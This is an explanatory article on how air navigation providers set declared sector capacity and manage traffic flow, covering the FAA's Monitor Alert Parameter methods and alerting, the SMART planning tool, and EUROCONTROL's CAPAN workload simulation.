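# Declared sector capacity and air traffic flow management: setting a limit on controller workload and holding demand below it

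## What a sector is, and why the controller's time limits its traffic

Air traffic flow management (ATFM) matches the number of flights bound for a piece of airspace, or for an airport, to the number that its controllers can safely handle. Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart once they are moving, while flow managers work hours or days ahead, mostly by changing when flights leave and which route they take. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the common rules of civil aviation, requires ATFM wherever traffic sometimes exceeds the capacity that air traffic control has declared, or looks likely to. The rule is in Annex 11 to ICAO's founding convention, and CANSO's *Air Traffic Management ATFM Toolkit a Reference for Air Navigation Service Providers* (2026) quotes the version in force. CANSO is the trade body of air navigation providers,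 the organisations that run air traffic control in a country or region, such as DSNA in France and the Air Traffic Organization of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### Sectors and the people who work them

Air traffic control providers divide their airspace into sectors, which are blocks that usually have a floor and a ceiling as well as sides. One controller or a small team handles each sector on its own radio frequency. The FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity* describes three stacked sectors east of El Paso. The lowest reaches from the ground to 26,000 feet, the second lies above it up to 35,000 feet, and the third covers everything from 36,000 feet up. An airliner crossing the United States passes through a series of sectors, and each controller hands it on to the next.

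In the United States, 22 control centres handle the en-route part of flights, between the climb away from one airport and the descent towards another. According to AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control*, a centre's operations room holds 50 to 60 consoles. *Part 2. Air Route Traffic Control Centers*, a chapter of the FAA's standing orders, assigns two positions to an ordinary sector. The radar controller talks to the pilots and is responsible for the sector. The radar associate reads flight plans, identifies aircraft that will come into conflict and coordinates traffic movements with neighbouring sectors. According to the FAA's *Jacksonville Air Route Traffic Control Center*, a third controller, the tracker, joins them when traffic is unusually heavy. A trainee at Jacksonville joins one area of the centre and has to qualify on every sector and position in it, so a centre that is short of controllers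 in one area cannot easily move them in from another.

Flow managers work separately from controllers and do a different job. Staff at the FAA's national Command Center watch traffic across the whole country. The center began in 1970 at the agency's headquarters and has been in Warrenton, Virginia, since 2011, according to *Facility Spotlight* (2016), a page by NATCA, the American controllers' union.

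In Europe the central body is the Network Manager, a function of the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL. Its operations centre in Brussels serves 43 states, from Iceland and Morocco to Armenia. Each control centre also has access to a flow management position, a desk run by people who know the local sectors and their staffing, though in some countries one desk covers several centres. The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) makes the local position responsible for supplying the capacity figures and gives it the final decision on restricting traffic in its own area if the parties cannot agree. The manual makes the Network Manager responsible for measures that affect several areas, such as rerouting a whole flow.

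### Declared capacity

Annex 11 defines declared capacity as a measure of the ability of the air traffic control system, or any part of it down to a single working position, to serve aircraft during normal activities. It is expressed as the number of aircraft entering a given portion of airspace in a given period. Whoever sets the figure must allow for weather, how the control unit has arranged its sectors, the staff and equipment available, and "any other factors that may affect the workload of the controller". IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, calls that workload the primary element in declared capacity.

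A capacity defined for "normal activities" may not fit a particular day, so ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026) distinguishes strategic capacity from operational capacity. Strategic capacity, which the guidance treats as another name for declared capacity, is the figure for normal conditions. A provider sets it for a season or a year and revises it after a lasting change, such as a new runway or a smaller permitted distance between aircraft. Operational capacity is that figure after flow managers adjust it for the day's conditions, such as storms or a controller calling in sick. Some providers skip the seasonal figure and calculate a new one every day.

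The adjustment can come in the middle of an hour. Suppose a location can take 60 aircraft an hour until 09:40 and then only 30. The Network Manager's software weights each rate by the share of the hour it covers and shows a capacity of 50 for the hour from 09:00 (60 × 40/60 + 30 × 20/60).

The two terms come from a proposed amendment to Annex 11 that would also remove the current condition about traffic exceeding capacity. El Khoury's *ATFM New Provisions* (2026) explains that states would have to arrange flow management for all controlled airspace and for designated airports, and declare both kinds of capacity. ICAO consulted its members between September 2025 and February 2026 and scheduled the final review by its Air Navigation Commission for June. The amendment is planned to apply from 2030, according to ICAO's *Outcomes from ATFM & A-CDM/SG/16* (2026).

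A declared capacity is only an estimate of how much traffic a controller will find manageable, and European practice distinguishes exceeding a set rate from overloading a controller. Pierre defines an over-delivery as occurring when more aircraft enter a restricted sector than the rate set by flow managers allows. An overload occurs when a controller reports having had to handle more traffic than he or she considered safe. Either can happen without the other. A controller may have no difficulty with a few extra aircraft in steady cruise, but a line of thunderstorms can cause an overload even when the aircraft count is well below the limit.

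### Entry counts and occupancy counts

Flow managers count traffic in two ways. An entry count is the number of aircraft that enter a sector in a period, usually an hour. An occupancy count is the number inside it at the same moment or minute. One simple relation connects them, which queueing theorists call Little's law:

aircraft in the sector = entry rate × average time in the sector

If 100 aircraft enter a sector in an hour and each stays 6 minutes, the sector holds 10 at once on average. If each stays 12 minutes, it holds 20. An hourly entry limit that suits a small sector may therefore be much too high for a large one, and a headwind that slows every aircraft raises the occupancy even if no more flights enter.

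The relation holds for averages, but a controller works minute by minute. If 40 of the 100 aircraft enter within ten minutes, at four a minute, and each still stays 6 minutes, the sector holds 24 aircraft by the sixth minute of the rush. It holds about 7 for the rest of the hour, and the hourly entry count is still 100. *Hourly Entry Count Versus Occupancy Count Relationship* (Dalichampt and Plusquellec, 2007), a EUROCONTROL research note, gives an example in which 32 entries an hour go with anything from 3 to 12 aircraft at a time.

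Rolling the hour forward in steps catches some of this. The Network Manager's default display counts a full hour of traffic every 20 minutes, so the count for 10:00 to 11:00 is followed by one for 10:20 to 11:20. Flynn's *Defining and Managing capacities* lists one morning's counts against a capacity of 50. The count is 52 at 07:00 and falls to 45 at 07:20, a brief excess that a flow manager might let pass. From 08:20 the counts are 63, 65, 63 and 56 before they return to 50, and a flow manager would have more reason to act when traffic stays about a quarter above capacity for that long.

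Occupancy is closer to what the controller experiences, but declared capacity is defined by entries because they are easier to forecast. A flow manager can predict an hourly entry count by knowing roughly when each flight will arrive, but predicting how many aircraft will be inside at 10:17 requires knowing each arrival time to within a minute or two. A flight still at the gate can easily slip by ten minutes. Dalichampt and Plusquellec found that the more flight data a measure of instant load requires, the more it suffers from errors in those data and the less far ahead it is useful.

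European flow management uses both counts. Local flow positions may set one occupancy value for a momentary peak and a lower one for a level that controllers can sustain, while the Network Manager bases its decisions on entries. Between September and December 2025, EUROCONTROL ran a trial that applied entry and occupancy limits to a sector at the same time. EUROCONTROL's *Occupancy procedure Operational Trial 2025* (2025) recommends the occupancy limit for short peaks.

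### Why time runs out before space

Separation rules alone would allow many times more traffic than any provider declares. Controllers using radar can generally keep aircraft at the same level 5 nautical miles apart, and at cruising heights 1,000 feet of vertical distance is enough. At 450 knots, a stream of aircraft 5 miles apart passes a given point at 90 an hour. If seven such streams used alternate levels from 29,000 to 41,000 feet, leaving the others for oncoming traffic, a single airway would carry 630 an hour in one direction, compared with Flynn's sample capacity of 50.

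The controller's attention is the first limit on a sector's traffic. Each aircraft has to check in by radio, get a clearance and be handed over to the next sector, and many need to change height on the way. The controller must also keep scanning for conflicts, and that work grows faster than the traffic because 10 aircraft make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Most pairs never come near each other, but the controller still has to rule them out. Radio time is also limited, since only one person can usefully speak on a frequency at a time. The FAA concludes from operational experience that a controller's physical and mental work is a safer basis for capacity than the geometry of the airspace. Providers commonly call a sector full when the tasks they can time take up 70 to 80% of the controller's hour.

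The best evidence comes from sectors that providers have split. Jacksonville's centre had a sector over the Gulf, ZJX30, that extended from the surface with no ceiling and was routinely over capacity. Its peak capacity was 21 aircraft in 15 minutes. On 23 January 2025 the FAA split it at 37,000 feet and gave the upper part its own frequency and controllers. The lower part now has a peak capacity of 20 and the upper part 21, so the same airspace can take almost twice the traffic if flights are spread between the two layers.

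Splitting sectors helps only up to a point. Aircraft cross a smaller sector faster, and a larger share of the controller's work goes into handing them over. The next sector must also be able to take them. A second new sector at Jacksonville opened on the same day but was used only to a limited extent at first, partly because it might have sent too much eastbound traffic onward.

In some places, the spacing between aircraft limits traffic before the controller's workload does. Over oceans beyond the reach of radar, aircraft that report their position by data link about every half hour may need 50 miles between them, which cuts the flow on one level from 90 aircraft an hour to 9. Spacing also limits landings on a runway. By Flynn's arithmetic, arrivals at 150 knots give 50 landings an hour if they are 3 miles apart and only 30 if they are 5 miles apart, however quick the controller is. The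 claim that workload sets the limit applies to busy airspace under radar, where most en-route delay arises.

A sector's capacity also depends on the particular people working it. Flynn defines capacity as the safe throughput of "an individual or small team", which changes with experience, fatigue, the hour of the night and how many hours they must keep up the pace. A declared number does not reflect these differences.

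### Acting before the aircraft arrive

An aircraft in flight cannot stop. A controller who has too many can slow some down, turn them off their route or put them in a holding pattern, but each of these takes instructions and monitoring, which add to the controller's workload. The FAA's own workload model includes delaying an aircraft among the tasks that use up a controller's time. Refusing to accept more traffic moves the problem to the previous sector, whose controller then has to keep aircraft that were due to leave.

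Delay is cheapest and safest on the ground, so flow managers try to act before a flight takes off. If a flight would reach the busy sector 90 minutes after take-off, they have to see the problem and change the departure time more than 90 minutes ahead, using a forecast that is less reliable because it is made so early. The Network Manager can assign take-off times only within its 43 states and in adjacent regions that cooperate with it. It cannot hold back flights already on their way from farther away, so it has to make room for them by delaying flights that are still on the ground.

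The procedure is broadly the same in most places. The provider first sets a capacity for each sector and each arrangement of sectors. Flow managers then forecast demand. In Europe the forecast for the coming six days starts from past traffic and airlines' stated intentions. Flow managers replace these with flight plans as they are filed, replace planned take-off times with assigned ones, and use radar positions once the aircraft is airborne.

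When forecast demand exceeds capacity, the preferred remedy is to add capacity. Pierre lists four ways to do this: opening more sectors, obtaining airspace from the military, making the traffic simpler to handle, and negotiating a higher figure with the centre concerned. The next option is to use spare capacity elsewhere by changing flights' routes or heights, or by having them depart earlier. Restriction comes last in the list, although flow managers may combine it with the other measures. In Europe it usually means a regulation, which limits the rate of entry by assigning take-off times. The American equivalent for a crowded airport is the ground delay program. Both the European and American systems can also require a minimum distance between successive aircraft in the air.

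Starting the next day, analysts compare the plan with what happened. They look at how much delay the measures caused, where traffic exceeded the allowed rate, and what controllers and airlines reported. Their findings go into the next plan.

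## Setting a sector's alert value in the United States

The FAA gives each en-route sector a Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), a threshold for the number of aircraft inside the sector at once. When the Traffic Flow Management System, the software that forecasts traffic, predicts a count above the MAP, it alerts traffic managers, but people decide what to do. A sector with a MAP of 15 may hold 17 aircraft for a few minutes if the people responsible expect to cope. Analysts still often treat MAP values as capacities, and Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model Final Report*, offered a new workload model for estimating sector capacity.

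### The 1995 formula

From 1995 until late 2018 the FAA calculated alert values from the average time that aircraft spend in a sector. The calculation started from a judgement about how much traffic a sector handles well. According to ICAO's guidance, the FAA assumed that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes and no more than 18 in any one minute. The limit of 25 gives the controller's time per aircraft:

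900 seconds ÷ 25 aircraft = 36 seconds per aircraft

So the 36 seconds per aircraft did not come from timing controllers at work. At that rate, 25 aircraft fill the whole 15 minutes, so the 36 seconds has to cover scanning the screen and thinking ahead as well as the radio calls.

If each aircraft needs 36 seconds of attention during its stay, the controller can handle as many at once as there are 36-second portions in the average stay:

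MAP = average minutes in the sector × 60/36

If aircraft take 9 minutes (540 seconds) on average to cross a sector, its MAP is 540 ÷ 36, or 15. Little's law gives the same result, since 25 aircraft in 15 minutes is 100 an hour, and at that rate a 9-minute crossing puts an average of 15 aircraft in the sector at once. The formula in effect fixes the entry rate at 100 an hour for every sector and converts it into an occupancy count.

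The FAA rounded the results and printed them in its standing orders:

| Average minutes in sector | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

The FAA allowed no baseline above 18, as the last column shows, although the formula would give 20 for a 12-minute sector and 33 for a 20-minute one. In large sectors, the cap therefore set the value and the 36-second figure had no effect. A sector that holds 18 aircraft for 20 minutes each takes in 54 an hour, about half the rate that the formula assumes elsewhere.

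Control centres could depart from the table within limits. Under the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter* (2014), an earlier edition of the rules, a centre could raise or lower a baseline value by up to 3, so the 9-minute sector could have any value from 12 to 18. A larger change needed the agreement of the centre's traffic management unit (its flow management desk) and of representatives of the controllers who worked the sector. Under the order, centres were also to lower the value temporarily in bad conditions and raise it again afterwards, though never above the baseline or the documented local figure.

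### Testing the formula at Miami Center

In 2016, two FAA analysts and a contractor checked how well the formula described real sectors. For *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, Hanson, Gulding and Afshar reconstructed when each flight entered and left the sectors of Miami Center. Their data covered 779,095 flights through 42 sectors in five months of 2015.

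Hanson and colleagues first checked how stable the average was. The order required centres to use flights between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., Monday to Friday of a single week, but did not specify which week. The researchers repeated the calculation for seven weeks in October and November, which they had expected to be similar. The choice of week changed a sector's value by 1.9 aircraft on average and by as much as 4.6. The largest change exceeded the 3 aircraft by which a centre could adjust the value without wider agreement.

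The hour of the day mattered even more in some sectors. In sector 3, aircraft spent 15.5 minutes on average, but the average for a single hour could differ from that by 7.6 minutes, enough to move the uncapped result by 12.6. The values were also uncertain because the order had no rule on whether to count flights that clipped a corner of a sector, some for as little as one second. Leaving out stays of less than a minute raised the average sector's value by 1.0 and one sector's by 3.3. Including or excluding flights that crossed the 7 o'clock boundaries made almost no difference.

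The analysts then compared the formula's results with Miami Center's published values. The figures below come from one week in October 2015.

| Sector | Average minutes in sector | MAP by formula | Published MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 14 |
| 19 | 16.0 | 18 | 18 |
| 43 | 24.6 | 18 | 19 |
| 46 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 15 |

Aircraft spend about the same time on average in sectors 3 and 19, so the formula gives both the capped value of 18. Miami Center kept 18 for sector 19 but set sector 3 at 10. Flight times in sector 19 are fairly similar, with more than half between 10 and 20 minutes. In sector 3, half the flights leave within about 10 minutes while others stay for over an hour, which suggests a mixture of short crossings and long transits that a controller has to fit around each other.

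For sector 46, by contrast, the formula gives a low value of 10.6 because flights there are short. But the flights are also very uniform, and the centre raised the value to 15. At 6.3 minutes per flight, 15 aircraft at a time amounts to about 142 an hour, which gives a controller 25 seconds for each. The same calculation gives 93 seconds per aircraft in sector 3. The pattern held when the analysts extended the comparison to 20 weeks of data. Of the nine sectors they list, the centre had set the values of three well above the formula's result, three well below it and three close to it.

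Local adjustment thus made up for a weakness in the formula, which used measurements of how long aircraft stayed in each sector but a fixed 36 seconds of controller attention for every aircraft. A value based on 36 seconds is too high where two streams merge, because each aircraft needs more instructions. It is too low, and can lead to needless restrictions, where all aircraft fly the same way at a steady height. Data on how long aircraft stayed were easy to get, but nobody had data on how long controllers spent on each aircraft in every sector.

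Hanson and colleagues also suggest that the median stay might work better than the average, because a few very long flights distort the average. Their own figures give this little support. With the median, the formula would give 17 for sector 3, still far above the published 10. It would give 8 for sector 4, further from the published 14 than the result using the average, and about 10 for sector 46, against a published 15. The median, like the average, leaves out how much work the flights create for the controller.

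The comparison cannot show that the published values were right. The centre's staff set them from experience, and the analysts had no record of the reasons. The analysts inferred that complexity explained the changes because the sectors with lowered values tended to have more variable traffic. They also studied only one centre, and its sectors over Florida and the Caribbean may be unusual.

The analysts also could not tell how much delay an unsuitable value caused, because the FAA did not store the traffic forecasts that prompted managers to act, and its delay database recorded the centre responsible for a delay but not the sector. The analysts advised the FAA to weigh the cost of a new formula against its benefit, since the centres had apparently already corrected the old one.

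### The workload-based method

The FAA replaced the formula two years later. Its notice *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), which took effect on 26 November 2018, gives the reasons. The old calculation did not account for the workload and complexity of particular sectors, or for changes in them over time. It also covered only single sectors, though centres often combine two or more when traffic is light. The notice calls the new method the "initial phase" of improving the alert function.

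The FAA developed the method with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that runs federally funded research centres. MITRE had worked on the problem for years; the Transportation Research Board's *Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (2010) dates the company's task-based model of sector capacity to the early 2000s. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes a MITRE model that adds up the time a controller spends on tasks and compares the total with a threshold. Its developers used field and laboratory observations to check how much of a controller's work the listed tasks covered and to set the model's parameters.

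ICAO's guidance explains the FAA's procedure. Analysts begin with the things that the radar controller does for traffic:

- accepting an aircraft into the sector and handing it on to the next
- handling arrivals and departures that need non-standard treatment
- changing aircraft's heights
- scanning the display
- coordinating with other sectors
- keeping aircraft separated
- delaying aircraft

Analysts estimate how long each task takes by watching controllers at work and by running simulations in which controllers take part. They then use past traffic records to add up the task times in every 15-minute interval of the day, with a new interval starting each minute.

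The workload threshold is 90% of the interval, or 810 seconds out of 900, whereas EUROCONTROL uses 70%. Suppose that 20 aircraft generate 750 seconds of work in good weather, which is 60 seconds below the threshold. If thunderstorms then make the controller reroute ten of them at 10 seconds each, the total rises to 850 seconds and exceeds the threshold, even though the number of aircraft has not changed.

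A single alert value has to cover both kinds of day, so analysts next sort the intervals by type of traffic. The types are cruise, transition (climbing or descending) and delay, alone or in combination, and each is split by whether keeping aircraft apart takes little or much work. Analysts give each type its own alert value, based on the highest traffic count observed. The guidance does not specify how they use the 810 seconds here, but presumably they look for the highest count at which the workload stayed within the threshold. They then multiply each type's value by the share of time the sector spends in that type of traffic, add up the products and round the total.

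The guidance works through a sample sector. One entry in its table is a misprint, which also appears in the FAA's slides on the method. For cruise with little separation work it prints a contribution of 8.13, but 22 × 32.4% is 7.13. The contributions below are recalculated from the alert values and shares:

| Type of traffic | Separation work | Alert value | Share of time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
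| Transition | low | 19 | 41.0% | 7.79 |
| Cruise | low | 22 | 32.4% | 7.13 |
| Delay and transition | low | 21 | 12.8% | 2.69 |
| Delay | low | 18 | 5.6% | 1.01 |
| Transition | high | 18 | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| Delay | high | 17 | 1.4% | 0.24 |
| Cruise | high | 19 | 0.8% | 0.15 |
| Delay and transition | high | 17 | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| **Total** | | | **99.7%** | **20.0** |

The corrected figure yields the stated MAP of 20. With 8.13 in its place, the total would round to 21.

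In the sample, the sector spends about 55% of its time handling types of traffic whose own alert values are below the averaged value of 20. Usually the difference is only one aircraft, because ordinary climbs and descents have a value of 19. But when the controller has to delay aircraft and also work hard to separate them, the value is 17, and the software still does not raise an alert until the count passes 20. A warning would be most useful in these periods, but they make up only about 2% of the sector's time and so have very little effect on the average.

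The highest count observed is also an imperfect guide to the highest count a controller could manage. Analysts have few chances to see a busy interval for a type of traffic that occurs 0.5% of the time, so its value may be low partly for that reason. One hint of this in the sample is that delay combined with transition has a value of 21, higher than either alone, although the combination should be harder to handle.

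Controllers and flow managers can still use their experience to adjust the new model's result, and they can add values for sector combinations that they use often. The current rules, in the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, contain neither the cap of 18 nor the free adjustment of 3. Any change to a baseline now needs the agreement of the traffic management unit and the controllers' representatives, and the unit has to record the reason. The rules also replace the table with a reference to a nationally developed workload model, so readers can no longer work out a sector's MAP from its average flight time.

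### From alert to action

The current order requires each centre's traffic management unit to set the alert function to look at least one hour ahead and recommends 1.5 to 2.5 hours. A note in the FAA's 2014 edition, absent from the current text, explained that the longer view was for planning. Managers were to act about an hour before the predicted overload, after checking newer data. They were to use restrictions mainly when traffic would reach or exceed the MAP for a sustained period, usually more than 5 minutes.

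Alerts are yellow or red. Hanson and colleagues describe yellow as traffic close to the MAP and red as traffic above it. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) links the colour to the status of the flights involved, which its charts divide into active and proposed. The FAA order does not define the colours but requires a different response to each. After a red alert, the unit analyses the period and always tells the controllers' area what to expect and what it recommends. After a yellow alert, it tells the area only if the analysis shows that abnormal conditions will reduce the sector's ability to handle traffic.

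Managers usually start with remedies that do not delay anyone. According to Hanson and colleagues, they may accept the extra traffic if it will not last long. They may also split the sector, which requires a free working position and a controller qualified to use it, or assign another controller to the same sector. In exceptional cases, when these steps are not enough, the centre asks for restrictions on traffic. It can require a minimum distance between successive aircraft, hold flights on the ground or in the air, or send some of them by another route.

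The original alert value may no longer fit after managers change a sector's staffing or boundaries. The Transportation Research Board found that MITRE's model covered only the radar controller's tasks, and that a further calculation was needed to determine when a sector required a second controller. Managers can change the MAP for the day, and the current order requires them to tell the national Command Center when they do. In 2016, however, flow managers told Hanson and colleagues that they often lowered their own tolerance during a storm without entering the lower number in the software, so the display kept comparing traffic with the old value.

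The centre must keep a record of each red alert for 45 days, up from 15 in the 2014 edition. The record includes the time, the expected impact, any action taken, and how the centre had staffed and combined its sectors. Analysts later examine the sector's traffic minute by minute to see whether the action, or the decision not to act, worked well.

The centre has to study the cause of repeated alerts if the same sector is overloaded at the same time every day or managers regularly need extra resources to cope. It may redesign the sector, spread the flow over other routes or ask airlines to change their operations. If it cannot solve the problem alone, because it lacks equipment or a neighbour will not agree, it passes the problem to the FAA's regional Service Area office with a report on what it has tried. That office has 60 days from receiving the report to send the Command Center a draft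 plan. The FAA's *Explanation of Changes* for the 2026 amendments to the order lists no change to this procedure.

### Why alerts flicker

The software predicts the number of aircraft in a sector for each minute, and it marks a whole 15-minute block if the prediction for any one minute exceeds the MAP. An alert can therefore come and go even though the sector's traffic has hardly changed.

Suppose a sector has a MAP of 15 and the forecast for 12:06 is 16 aircraft, because one is due to enter just before another leaves. The software marks the block from 12:00 to 12:15. A minute later, the updated forecast has the arriving aircraft entering slightly later, so the peak falls to 15 and the alert disappears. The next update may bring it back. Each time, a traffic manager has to look again at a problem that a controller would barely notice.

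The highest of 15 uncertain one-minute forecasts is much more likely to exceed a limit than any one of them. If each minute had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP) through forecasting error alone, the 15-minute block would have a 54% chance of an alert (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Neighbouring minutes contain mostly the same aircraft, so the real chance is lower than 54% but still above 5%.

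Gilbo and colleagues, who did their research for the FAA at the government's Volpe Center, collected two further complaints from traffic managers. The first is that the display shows a one-minute overload the same way as a 15-minute overload, although one minute does not represent the workload of the whole quarter-hour. The second is that the boundaries between blocks are fixed regardless of the traffic. Two busy minutes at 12:14 and 12:15 fall into different blocks and produce 30 minutes of alerts, while the same two minutes of traffic a minute earlier would produce 15.

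Their remedy uses separate conditions for starting and ending an alert. An alert begins only after a minimum number of overloaded minutes, which need not be consecutive. It ends only after a minimum number of consecutive normal minutes. With both numbers set at three, their example for the half hour from 12:00 runs as follows:

- The sector is over its MAP at 12:01, 12:04 and 12:07, with only two normal minutes between each. That makes three overloaded minutes close together, so the software declares an alert starting at 12:01.
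- The overloads continue until 12:11, and five normal minutes follow. The alert ends at 12:12, after 11 minutes.
- The sector is over again at 12:17 and 12:19, but four normal minutes come next. Two overloaded minutes are too few for an alert.
- Three overloaded minutes in a row, starting at 12:24, produce a second alert of 3 minutes.

The total is 14 alerted minutes, and the existing rule would give 30.

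The authors also applied the rule to forecasts for a few dozen sectors from April 2009 and April 2010. The existing method produced 783 alerts lasting a total of 17,610 minutes. Requiring three overloaded minutes to start an alert and three minutes to end it cut this to 518 alerts and 4,007 minutes. Raising the starting requirement to eight minutes cut it further, to 135 alerts and 2,075 minutes. The condition for ending an alert affected how long alerts lasted but had little effect on how many there were.

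Part of this reduction is automatic, because the existing rule rounds every overload up to at least 15 minutes. The summary figures also do not show whether the remaining alerts matched the periods when controllers were overloaded, or how often alerts still appeared and disappeared between updates. Under the new rule, an alert would still appear and disappear if the forecast alternated between two and three overloaded minutes, though less often than if the forecast alternated around a single minute.

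Traffic managers would still want to know about brief overloads, so Gilbo and colleagues proposed showing these in another colour, such as pink. The short-term alerts could still flicker, but managers could tell them apart from sustained overloads by colour. The FAA's 2014 order had asked managers to make that distinction by judgement.

There is no public sign that the FAA adopted the rule. Gilbo and colleagues left open whether it should go into operation, and whether every sector should use the same two numbers. The 2018 reform changed how the FAA calculates the MAP, but the notice does not mention a new condition for triggering alerts. The current order still refers to red and yellow alerts without describing how the software determines them.

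### Replacing the software

The FAA is replacing the whole Traffic Flow Management System with Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS). FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford called the present technology "decades-old and struggling with performance and maintainability issues". According to the FAA's page *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, last updated in September 2025, the change will take about five years, and the new system must meet requirements equivalent to the old one's. It will show traffic, weather and restrictions on one display. The page does not indicate whether the FAA will keep the rule that alerts a block on its busiest minute.

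In June 2026 the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to build FMDS and an addition called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the press release announcing the contract, describes SMART as a way to find conflicts between schedules and available capacity days, weeks or months ahead. A sector alert comes only a few hours before the traffic. If SMART works as intended, airlines and the FAA will already have moved some of the flights that would have caused an alert.

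SMART is already in use, although its parent system is not complete. The FAA started using it on 21 September 2026 around the Washington area's three main airports and announced on 10 November that it was extending its use to all 22 en-route centres. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington study its output and send recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to the centres. Local managers decide whether to follow them. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

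There is little evidence on SMART's performance. The FAA credits it with helping to reroute 180 flights by the time of the November announcement, fewer than four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the Washington trial until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards for going nationwide. The FAA announced the extension 50 days after the launch, and as Ryan notes, its statement did not address the questions about testing and training.

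## Setting a sector's declared capacity in Europe, Brazil and elsewhere

In Europe, each national provider decides how much traffic its sectors can take and declares the figures to the Network Manager. Providers can choose their own method, and ICAO accepts in its guidance for Asia and the Pacific that there is no universal rule. Some providers mainly watch and interview their controllers, while others simulate the controller's work task by task.

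### Who declares what

The basic European figure is an hourly count of entries, which the Network Manager calls a monitoring value. Pierre defines it as the agreed number of flights that may enter in a rolling hour before the parties consider acting together. Like the American MAP, it is not a hard limit. If flow managers decide to restrict traffic, they set a separate rate, which may differ from the monitoring value.

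The local flow management position enters the capacity values in the Network Manager's software. Its staff check them from six days ahead and can change them on the day. The provider is responsible for their accuracy and can also raise them for the longer term. International Airport Review's *Greater focus on capacity as air traffic growth returns* (2010) reports that the Maastricht centre did so in 2010, when it expected traffic growth to return to its pre-recession rate.

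Many flow positions also set a peak and a sustained occupancy value for a sector. If the peak value is 14 and the sustained value is 11, the software colours a minute red when the forecast for it is 15 aircraft. A forecast of 12 or 13 causes no alarm by itself. The software colours a period orange only if the count exceeds 11 more than a set number of times within a set interval, for example more than five times in 15 minutes. The orange period includes any quieter minutes in between. European flow managers therefore already have a display that separates short overloads from long ones, as Gilbo and colleagues proposed for the United States.

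These values depend heavily on local judgement. If a flow position has no access to the software, the Network Manager's staff will enter a new hourly figure for it, but not a new occupancy value. *Occupancy Peak Estimation from Sector Geometry* (2018), a study of sectors at Bordeaux, used machine learning to estimate peak values from a sector's shape and traffic. It trained its model on the values that the flow position had already chosen. Such a model can show that one sector's value is out of line with the others, but not whether the values as a whole are too high.

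### Simulating the controller's hour

EUROCONTROL's own method of estimating capacity is CAPAN (ATC Capacity Analyser), a fast-time simulation in which a computer runs through a day's traffic with no people taking part. According to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, EUROCONTROL carries out these studies free of charge for its member states.

A study starts with a typical 24 hours of traffic from EUROCONTROL's archive. Analysts add the sector boundaries, the climb and cruise performance of each aircraft type, and the centre's procedures. The software then simulates each flight through the airspace. Events such as entering a sector or starting a descent trigger tasks for the controllers, and each task has a fixed duration in seconds. The tasks fall into five categories: handling flight data, searching for conflicts, coordinating with other sectors, routine radio calls, and radar work,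 which includes resolving conflicts.

A log presented by Zenner (2025) lists the work of executive controllers, who talk to the pilots, and planning controllers, who assist them, for what appears to be one flight through two neighbouring sectors. In each sector, the executive controller spends 5 seconds on a conflict search, 10 on the aircraft's first call and 10 on its last. The planning controller spends 7 seconds on receiving the flight's progress strip and 8 on the conflict search. In total, the flight takes 46 seconds of the executive controller's time in one sector, where it stays for 27 minutes, and 53 seconds in the other, where it stays for 11. At about 50 seconds each, 50 flights would take up 42 minutes of an executive controller's hour, not counting time spent resolving conflicts.

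Conflicts between aircraft add to the controller's workload. CAPAN distinguishes at least nine types, depending on whether two aircraft are on the same, crossing or opposite tracks and on whether neither, one or both are climbing or descending. Analysts have to decide how close two aircraft must come before a controller would monitor them or step in. *Capacity Planning and Assessment* (Russo, 2016) gives the example of a fast aircraft catching up with a slower one where the required separation is 5 nautical miles. A controller who expects the gap to shrink to 6 miles steps in, even though 6 miles is permitted. If the gap will stay at 10 miles, the controller does not step in but may monitor the aircraft. Choosing larger distances increases the estimated workload for the same traffic and so lowers the calculated capacity.

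One day's traffic may be unusually easy or difficult, so analysts normally run the simulation 25 times with different entry times and aircraft performance. If a sector is too quiet to test, they add copies of its flights. The software adds up each controller's task times over every 60-minute period, with a new period starting each minute. Analysts plot this workload against the number of flights that entered the sector and fit a curve through the points. The sector's capacity is the number of entries at which the curve reaches 70% of working time, or 42 minutes in the hour.

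Zenner shows the curve for one sector, from 20 runs of a day with 510 flights:

workload (%) = 0.0163 × entries² + 1.1526 × entries

The executive controller is busy 30% of the time with 20 entries an hour and 72% of the time with 40. The figure reaches 70% at about 39 entries. The first flight adds 42 seconds of work and the fortieth adds 88, as one would expect if each extra aircraft can conflict with all those already in the sector. Zenner's chart marks a range of 35 to 41 flights, and a provider would have to choose a single number from it.

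EUROCONTROL also attaches descriptions to lower levels of workload:

| Share of the hour | Recorded working time | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 42 minutes or more | Overload |
| 54–69% | 32–41 minutes | Heavy load |
| 30–53% | 18–31 minutes | Medium load |
| 18–29% | 11–17 minutes | Light load |
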